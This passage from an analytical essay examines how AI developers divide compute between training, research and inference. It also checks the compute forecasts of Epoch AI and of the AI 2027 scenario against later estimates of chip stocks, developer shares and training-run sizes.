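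| Used for one four-month run | 140,000 | 0.7% |

The last figure is less than 30% of 870,000 because OpenAI's fleet quadrupled during the year. If it grew steadily, the R&D fleet averaged about 470,000 H100e. At 30% utilisation, 140,000 H100e working for four months would perform about 4 × 10²⁶ operations.

This last step is much less certain than the others. If there had been three equal runs instead of one, each would have used about 47,000 H100e. If the share had been MiniMax's 22.6% instead of 10%, a single run would have used about 320,000 H100e.

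Meta's figures provide a partial check on the example's 140,000 H100e, which equal 15% of OpenAI's average fleet in 2025. Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest training run Meta disclosed in 2025, used 32,000 H100s, or about 13% of the 248,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates Meta had for frontier AI at the end of 2024. Meta had also built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models, so even the size of a training cluster can overstate the size of a run.

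The number of chips a run needs also depends on how long it lasts. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier models has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020. It expects runs longer than about nine months to be uneconomic, since a developer could get a better result by waiting for better chips and methods. Over nine months, the run in the example would need only 63,000 H100e.

A developer also cannot easily put its whole fleet on one run. Anthropic uses Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips from several cloud companies, and its software assigns each job to suitable chips. Pre-training normally runs on one type of chip, so the total across all four types overstates what is available for a single run.

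### Why training and inference might cost about the same

A developer can often improve a model's answers by using more compute either in training or each time the model runs. Training a small model for longer reduces the compute needed for each answer, while a less thoroughly trained model may do as well if it reasons for longer or makes several attempts. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) surveys such methods and finds that, for several of them, cutting compute roughly tenfold in either training or inference requires something like a tenfold increase in the other.

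Erdil used this trade-off in *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (2024) to argue that the two budgets should be of similar size. Let T be the compute spent on training a model and I the compute spent on running it for all its users. Suppose that adding 1% to T allows the developer to cut I by r% without making the answers worse. The total is lowest when the last 1% added to training costs exactly as much as it saves on inference:

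**T = r × I**

If r is 1, the product T × I is constant for a given quality of answer, so the training and inference budgets should be equal to minimize their total. If the product must be 36, for example, using 12 for training and 3 for inference makes a total of 15, while using 6 for each makes a total of 12.

The result holds for any number of users. With four times as many users, the required product would be 144, and the total would be lowest with 12 on each. The developer should meet the extra demand by doubling both budgets, because more users make it worthwhile to train a model that is cheaper to run.

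The argument depends on the trade-off staying close to one for one and on the developer being able to move compute freely between training and inference. Both assumptions can fail, because longer reasoning helps more on mathematics than on recalling facts, and some chips are much better at one use than the other. Even if both hold, a growing company trains a model for next year's larger number of users, so its training budget should exceed its current inference budget.

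The observed splits fit the theory if T includes all R&D. OpenAI's 2025 split was even, as the theory predicts. Anthropic's 60:40 split would cost only 2% more than an even one, and OpenAI's 2024 split about 14% more. But this is a weak test, because such small differences give companies little reason to aim for an exactly even split. An even split could just as well result from how much money investors provide for research.

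The fit disappears if T includes only final training runs. If these take 10% of R&D compute, and R&D takes half of all compute, inference uses ten times as much compute as final runs. Under the one-for-one trade-off, that would take 74% more compute than an equal split. Counting all R&D seems more reasonable, because experiments also help developers build models that need less compute to run. However, experiments benefit many later models, which the simple formula doesn't cover.

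### Four ways to measure the split

A budget split equally in dollars is usually split unequally in other units, such as the number of chips. Suppose a company spends $500,000 an hour on training with GB200s and the same amount on inference with H200s. Epoch AI cites August 2025 rental prices of $3.30 an hour for a GB200 and $1.60 for an H200, so the company gets about 152,000 GB200s and 313,000 H200s. Suppose also that training runs at 30% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed and inference at 10%.

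| Measure | Training | Inference | Training's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money per hour | $500,000 | $500,000 | 50% |
| Number of chips | 152,000 | 313,000 | 33% |
| Operations performed, trillion per second | 114 million | 31 million | 79% |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 1.2 million | 1.5 million | 45% |

Training has 55% of the fleet, measured in H100e. It performs a much larger share of the operations because inference leaves more of the arithmetic units idle. The bandwidth row lists the maximum bandwidth the chips can deliver, although pre-training would leave much of its bandwidth unused.

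The share of final runs also depends on whether it is measured in spending or operations. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting time. If final runs take 10% of R&D spending at 30% utilisation and everything else runs at 15%, final runs perform 18% of the operations. An estimate of a training run's size from a budget should therefore take 10% of the budget and apply the final run's utilisation. Taking 18% instead would count the efficiency difference twice.

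### Where generated training data belongs

Generating text to train a model uses chips in the same way as answering customers, but its purpose is training. Denain and Wu count some of this work in the final run and some outside it. They class synthetic data as separate R&D, but their final runs include post-training, and therefore the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning.

In the main reinforcement learning run for Reflection AI's Beam, generating attempts took about 5.6 million GPU-hours. Counting that time as inference rather than training would cut Beam's training total, including pre-training, from about 10.2 million GPU-hours to 4.6 million. The reduction is much smaller when measured in arithmetic operations, because generating a token takes only a third as many operations as training on it.

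Generating data belongs with training in the theory of equal budgets, because a developer pays for it once per model, whereas the cost of serving customers grows with their number. But it belongs with inference when a developer is planning a fleet of chips, because it needs high memory bandwidth.

Some of this computing doesn't appear in the developer's budget. Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train MiniMax's models. Anthropic's chips generated Claude's answers, so the work counts as inference at Anthropic even though it contributed to training at MiniMax.

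## Forecasts of training compute and how they have fared

### Epoch AI's projection for 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined how long the largest training runs could keep growing at about 4× a year. At that rate, a run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 5,000 times as many as Llama 3 405B used. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four inputs would allow.

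| Possible limit | Largest run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electricity for a network of US data centres | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Epoch AI expected chip output to grow 30% to 100% a year, the pace at which makers were adding packaging and HBM capacity. It assumed that one developer would hold 10% to 40% of the world's stock, use about 80% of its chips for training, and train for two to nine months. Its median estimate was that a single run could use 100 million H100e, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ operations, with a range of 20 million to 400 million H100e. A developer with a quarter of the world's stock and 80% of its chips in training would reach that median only if the world had 500 million H100e.

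The 80% comes from the previous section's argument for equal training and inference budgets. If each model takes four times as much compute as the last, a developer that uses one unit of compute to serve the old model uses four to train the new one.

Electricity was a tighter limit. Training Llama 3 405B took 27 megawatts. Epoch AI expected chips in 2030 to be four times as efficient, the use of 8-bit numbers to double that efficiency, and training runs to last three times as long. A run 5,000 times larger would then need about 200 times the power, or 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI projected that AI in the United States would have 30 gigawatts in 2030, of which one company might use 8 gigawatts for a single run. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible, and that electricity would be the first constraint on anything larger.

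So far the projection appears to have underestimated supply. It cited expectations of 1.5 to 2 million H100 shipments in 2024, but Epoch AI's sales data imply 2.1 million H100s and H200s in the last nine months of that year alone. The compute forecast for the scenario *Europe 2031* (2026) puts the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. If the United States had 70% of that, it already had two thirds of its projected 2030 capacity. The stock of chips is also on course, since growth of 2.25× a year from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 would bring it to about 510 million by the end of 2029.

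The 80% looks much too high. In the earlier example based on OpenAI in 2025, one run used 140,000 H100e, or 8% of the company's fleet. Using 8% instead of 80% would lower the median for chips from 9 × 10²⁹ to 9 × 10²⁸ operations, which is below the trend.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

Dean's forecast of April 2025 covers a shorter period in more detail. He multiplies growth in computing power per unit of chip area (1.35× a year, in line with the historical trend) by growth in the total area of AI chips made (1.65× a year). He gets the 1.65× by assuming that packaging and HBM output would double each year, then dividing by about 1.2 because the products are becoming harder to make. The result is about 2.25× a year, enough to take the world's stock from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

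| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Chip area made, in H100-sized chips | 5.5 million | 9 million | 16 million | 25 million |
| H100e made | 5 million | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
| Stock at the end of the year, H100e | 8.5 million | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |

The 2027 efficiency figure is slightly above trend because Dean expects AI to help design specialised inference chips by then.

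He then follows a leading company, modelled on OpenAI, whose share of the stock grows from about 5% at the end of 2024 to between 15% and 20% at the end of 2027. This rising share contributes a factor of 1.5 a year, so the company's computing power grows 3.4× a year. About 40% of it goes to training until 2027, when training's share falls towards 20% and research experiments take up more.

Multiplying the stock by the two shares gives the number of chips used in each of the scenario's training runs. The fourth column below shows the operations recalculated at 30% utilisation.

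| Run | Stock × developer's share × run's share | H100e on the run | Operations at 30% | Dean's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0, Oct 2024–May 2025 | 10 million × 6% × 40% | 240,000 | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 1 × 10²⁷ |
| Agent-1, Jul 2025–Feb 2026 | 18 million × 9% × 40% | 650,000 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| Agent-2, Apr 2026–Mar 2027 | 38 million × 14% × 36% | 1.9 million | 1.8 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Agent-3, Mar–Aug 2027 | 60 million × 16% × 24% | 2.3 million | 1.1 × 10²⁸ | Adds 1 × 10²⁸ |
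| Agent-4, Aug–Dec 2027 | 80 million × 18% × 20% | 2.9 million | 1.1 × 10²⁸ | Adds 1 × 10²⁸ |

Agent-3 and Agent-4 add to Agent-2's total because Dean expects no large pre-training runs in 2027, only further post-training of the 2026 model. The recalculated figures match his except for Agent-0, which comes out 50% too high.

### Agent-1 step by step

- **Chips on the run:** 18 million × 9% × 40% = 648,000 H100e
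- **Useful speed:** 648,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 30% = 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations per second
- **Total:** 1.9 × 10²⁰ × 2 × 10⁷ seconds (nearly eight months) = 3.9 × 10²⁷ operations

Dean uses inconsistent figures for utilisation. His table of compute budgets uses 30%, a chart of the leading company's growth uses 40%, and a footnote uses 35% for pre-training and 20% for post-training. The table below changes one factor at a time, using these figures and evidence from earlier sections.

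| Change | Agent-1, in operations |
|---|---|
| None | 3.9 × 10²⁷ |
| Utilisation of 40% | 5.2 × 10²⁷ |
| Half the time at 35% and half at 20% | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Utilisation of 14%, as in Beam's pre-training with lost time included | 1.8 × 10²⁷ |
| 12 million H100e in service, the end-2025 figure with a two-quarter lag | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Developer's share of 11% | 4.8 × 10²⁷ |
| A run of four months | 1.9 × 10²⁷ |
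| Run's share of 8% | 0.8 × 10²⁷ |

The choice between 30% and 40% matters much less than the share of the fleet assigned to the run, and Dean had the least evidence for that share.

Utilisation matters more for the 2027 runs because post-training takes at least 90% of their compute. At the 20% utilisation given in the footnote, Agent-3 and Agent-4 would each add about 7 × 10²⁷ operations instead of 10²⁸.

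### Why the forecast switches to bandwidth

To estimate how many AI researchers the company could run, Dean switches from counting operations to measuring memory bandwidth, which usually limits decode. At the end of 2027, the company spends 6% of its compute on these AI researchers, which is equivalent to about 1 million H100s measured by operations but 2 million measured by bandwidth.

The difference comes from the inference chip he imagines for 2027. It is the size of a server, with the arithmetic of 100 H100s, 720 terabytes per second of bandwidth (about 200 H100s by his count) and 17.8 terabytes of memory. His example runs a model with 10 trillion weights at 4 bits each:

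- **Weights:** 10 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 5 terabytes
- **Memory left for caches:** 17.8 − 5 − 1.8 in reserve = 11 terabytes
- **Cache per conversation:** 2 (keys and values) × 250 layers × 50,000 numbers × 20,000 tokens × 0.5 bytes = 250 gigabytes
- **Conversations that fit:** 11 terabytes ÷ 250 gigabytes = 44

Dean gets 440 conversations by shrinking the cache to a tenth of its size to allow for grouped-query attention. This is reasonable, since groups of ten heads are within the range Erdil found in leading open models. But Dean makes this adjustment in a footnote, so a reader who uses only the dimensions in the main text will get a tenth of the output.

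Each decoding step reads 16 terabytes, so the server generates 720 ÷ 16 = 45 tokens per second for each conversation and 19,800 in total. At 30% of peak bandwidth, the level that fit Epoch AI's tests of Kimi K2.5, it would generate about 14 per second for each conversation.

Arithmetic could also limit speed at this batch size. If the model is dense, each token takes 2 × 10¹³ operations, so 19,800 tokens per second require 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. A hundred H100s can do half that at 8 bits. The server could reach 45 tokens per second for each sequence only if 4-bit arithmetic were twice as fast as 8-bit, and if arithmetic and memory both ran at their peak rates at the same time.

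A mixture-of-experts model would need less arithmetic but more memory. Dean treats a model with 20 trillion weights, of which 2.5 trillion are active, as equivalent to a dense one with 10 trillion. The mixture-of-experts model needs only a quarter of the arithmetic per token, but its weights fill 10 terabytes, leaving room for 240 conversations instead of 440.

The company can also run fewer copies at higher speed. If ten servers shared one set of weights and handled only ten conversations, each conversation could receive 1,350 tokens per second. Total output would be 13,500 tokens per second, compared with 198,000 if each server ran its own 440 conversations. For early 2027, Dean chooses an intermediate case of 300,000 copies, each running at 230 tokens per second, on 4,000 servers. Groups of four servers, with each group handling 300 conversations, would achieve this if communication between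 the servers caused no delay.

Dean uses bandwidth to measure the work of running AI researchers, but operations to measure the work of generating attempts for reinforcement learning in post-training. This looks odd, because the two are the same kind of work.

### The stock of chips

Dean's forecast of 18 million H100e for the end of 2025 falls between Epoch AI's later estimates of 20 million sold and 16 million running. His growth rate was too low and his starting point too high, so the errors partly cancelled. Dean forecast 2.1-fold growth from 8.5 million, while Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which implies about 7 million at the start of the year.

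The forecast for 2026 also looks accurate. If sales have followed the recent trend, at least 45 million H100e will have been sold by the end of December, compared with Dean's forecast of 40 million. Another year of 2.5-fold growth would put the total slightly above his forecast of 100 million for the end of 2027, though the memory shortage could prevent that. Metaculus' *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025), a page on a forecasting website, shows a lower estimate of 64.8 million. Three people contributed to that estimate, and if the total is 45 million at the end of 2026, sales would have to fall in 2027 for it to be right.

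Dean's estimates of cost and electricity have been less accurate. He expected AI data centres to need 15 gigawatts in 2025, half the *Europe 2031* figure for the start of 2026. Some of the capacity in the *Europe 2031* figure may have been waiting for chips, but Dean also assumed only 750 watts per H100e, less than even a GB200 needs before cooling. He expected spending on AI data centres to reach $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, but Epoch AI found in May 2026 that capital spending was already approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion. If he had started from a fixed budget of money or power, he would have forecast too many chips.

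### The developers' shares

The forecast has held up well for the leading company. It gave Agent-1 9% of a stock of 18 million H100e, or 1.62 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million at the end of 2025, which was 8.7% of the chips sold by then and 10.9% of those running. Dean forecast an average of 1 million for 2025, and OpenAI's fleet averaged about 900,000 if it grew steadily over the year.

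The next two years of his forecast are also close to OpenAI's plans. He expects the leading company to have 15 to 20 million H100e at the end of 2027. OpenAI's internal forecast for that year is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts, and 12 gigawatts of GB200s would equal 14.5 million H100e. More efficient Rubin chips would raise the total.

His forecasts for individual companies were less reliable. He expected xAI to add 1.3 million H100e in 2025, but the company, now SpaceXAI, ended the year with about 615,000 in total. Someone who had picked xAI as the leading company would have overestimated its fleet by more than a factor of two, even with an accurate world total.

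### The largest training run

The largest training run Epoch AI has estimated is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is half of what Dean forecast for Agent-0 and an eighth of what he forecast for Agent-1, which was due to finish in February 2026.

That month the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. Its *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that compute growth was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. The group's best guess was that no leading company had trained anything substantially larger than OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, but it had "extremely wide uncertainty". According to *Slowdown After 2028*, training GPT-4.5 may have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the size Dean had assumed for an OpenAI run in 2024.

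| Link | Dean's forecast | Later estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold, 16 million running | Held |
| Leading developer's share | 9% | 9–11% | Held |
| Share of its fleet on one run | 40% | About 8% in the OpenAI example | Probably too high |
| Utilisation | 30% | About 14% to 41% in published pre-training runs | Plausible, but high for reinforcement learning |
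| Largest run by February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ operations | 5 × 10²⁶ for the largest known | Probably too high |

An undisclosed run could change the last row, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rarely publish their training compute. But a run as large as Agent-1 would have been difficult for OpenAI at the time. If OpenAI's fleet kept growing at the 2025 rate, it averaged roughly 1.4 million H100e between July 2025 and February 2026. About half of that served customers. Agent-1 would have needed 648,000 H100e for eight months, which is more than 90% of the remaining half.

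Grok 4 shows that a developer can devote a larger share of its chips to one training run than the OpenAI example suggests. At 30% utilisation, 5 × 10²⁶ operations would occupy all 200,000 Hopper chips in Colossus 1 for more than three months. A company with a larger fleet that devoted a similar share to one run could have trained a model several times larger without disclosing it.

If OpenAI quadruples its computing power again in 2026, as Epoch AI's May analysis suggests, it will have about 7 million H100e by the end of December. An Agent-1 run would then need only 9% of the fleet, so fleet size would no longer make such a run unlikely. The forecast of Agent-1's size may turn out to be about right but a year early.

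### The objection about Chinese production

Soon after publication, a reader complained in an online discussion of Huawei's CloudMatrix that the forecast's production section ignored China. The complaint is fair about that section, because Dean models output from the capacity of TSMC and SK hynix and includes no estimate for Huawei. A contributor to *AI 2027* replied that the forecast counts Chinese-made, smuggled and legally imported chips when it divides the world's stock among users.

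The omission has had little effect on the total, because Huawei and Cambricon chips made up only about 4% of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

If anything, Dean's forecast of China's share of compute was too high. He estimated that Chinese companies used 14% of the world's compute in late 2024, including about half of what the smaller countries owned, and expected the share to stay near 13%. The earlier estimate for the end of 2025 was about 9%, although it leaves out chips rented abroad. Dean also excludes chips with a total processing performance below 4,000, so he does not count the 1.5 million H20s. The exclusion matters little for training, but it makes the forecast a poor guide to how many AI agents China could run.

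*Europe 2031* expects China's share of compute to rise from about 11% to 15% by 2031. It measures compute in gigawatts, which makes China's share look larger because its chips do less work per watt. In H100 equivalents, it puts China's current share at only about 5%.

### Forecasts since then

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) again finds that growth in training compute, investment and energy could continue until the end of the decade. It names a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* (2025) projects that the largest runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, a range that includes the 8 gigawatts projected in 2024. It also finds that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved about 40% a year, faster than the 28% assumed in 2024.

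Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a more pessimistic forecast. A cluster of 100,000 chips usually takes one to two years to build, although xAI built the first stage of Colossus, which was that size, in 122 days. Meta's Hyperion, which will draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years. If each larger generation of data centre takes longer to build, the time between jumps in training compute grows, even when money and chips are available.

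Growth in the developer's share of the world's compute provides a factor of four in Dean's 40-fold growth for the leading company, but Epoch AI pointed out in May 2026 that this share has a limit. If Anthropic and OpenAI together have 20% of the world's compute and their fleets quadruple each year while the world's stock triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world's stock does. Keeping up 4× growth would then mean more than doubling capital spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. *Slowdown After 2028* likewise forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029.

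*Europe 2031* builds on Dean's work but adds a constraint he left out, the supply of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. In 2025 the AI Futures Project forecast 435 gigawatts of AI compute in 2030. *Europe 2031* forecasts about 370 gigawatts in 2031, with annual growth falling from 2.2× now to 1.25× by then. To check this forecast, it estimates that about 700 lithography machines in 2031 could have supported 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI chips since 2026 if they made nothing else. Half of that capacity would be enough.

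Growth in gigawatts understates growth in computing power. Going from 30 to 370 gigawatts is a 12-fold increase in five years. If computing power per watt also improves by 26% to 40% a year, the stock grows 39- to 66-fold, to between 0.8 and 1.3 billion H100e. That would be enough for the training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations that Epoch AI projected in 2024, which would need about 20 million H100e. Whether anyone trains such a model depends more on how developers divide their chips than on how many chips exist.

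The AI Futures Project has changed its view of progress for reasons that have little to do with the size of training runs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them, including Dean, now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

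Research progress can therefore run ahead of the scenario while the largest known training run lags behind it. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that METR did not find faster growth in training compute to be a large part of the explanation. Tadepalli thinks compute for experiments is a likely driver. Dean's forecast gave experiments only 6% of the leading company's compute in 2026, rising to 35% at the end of 2027. The accounts of OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai suggest that research outside the final training runs already took a much larger share in 2024 and 2025, although their figures also include synthetic data and abandoned models.

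Better disclosure could replace some of this guesswork. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly publish how they use their compute and have an independent auditor check the figures. Their illustrative disclosure assigns 64% to research on capabilities, 19% to serving customers and 7% to idle chips. Such figures would show forecasters the split between research and customers, but to estimate the size of a training run they would also need to know how much of the research compute went to final runs.
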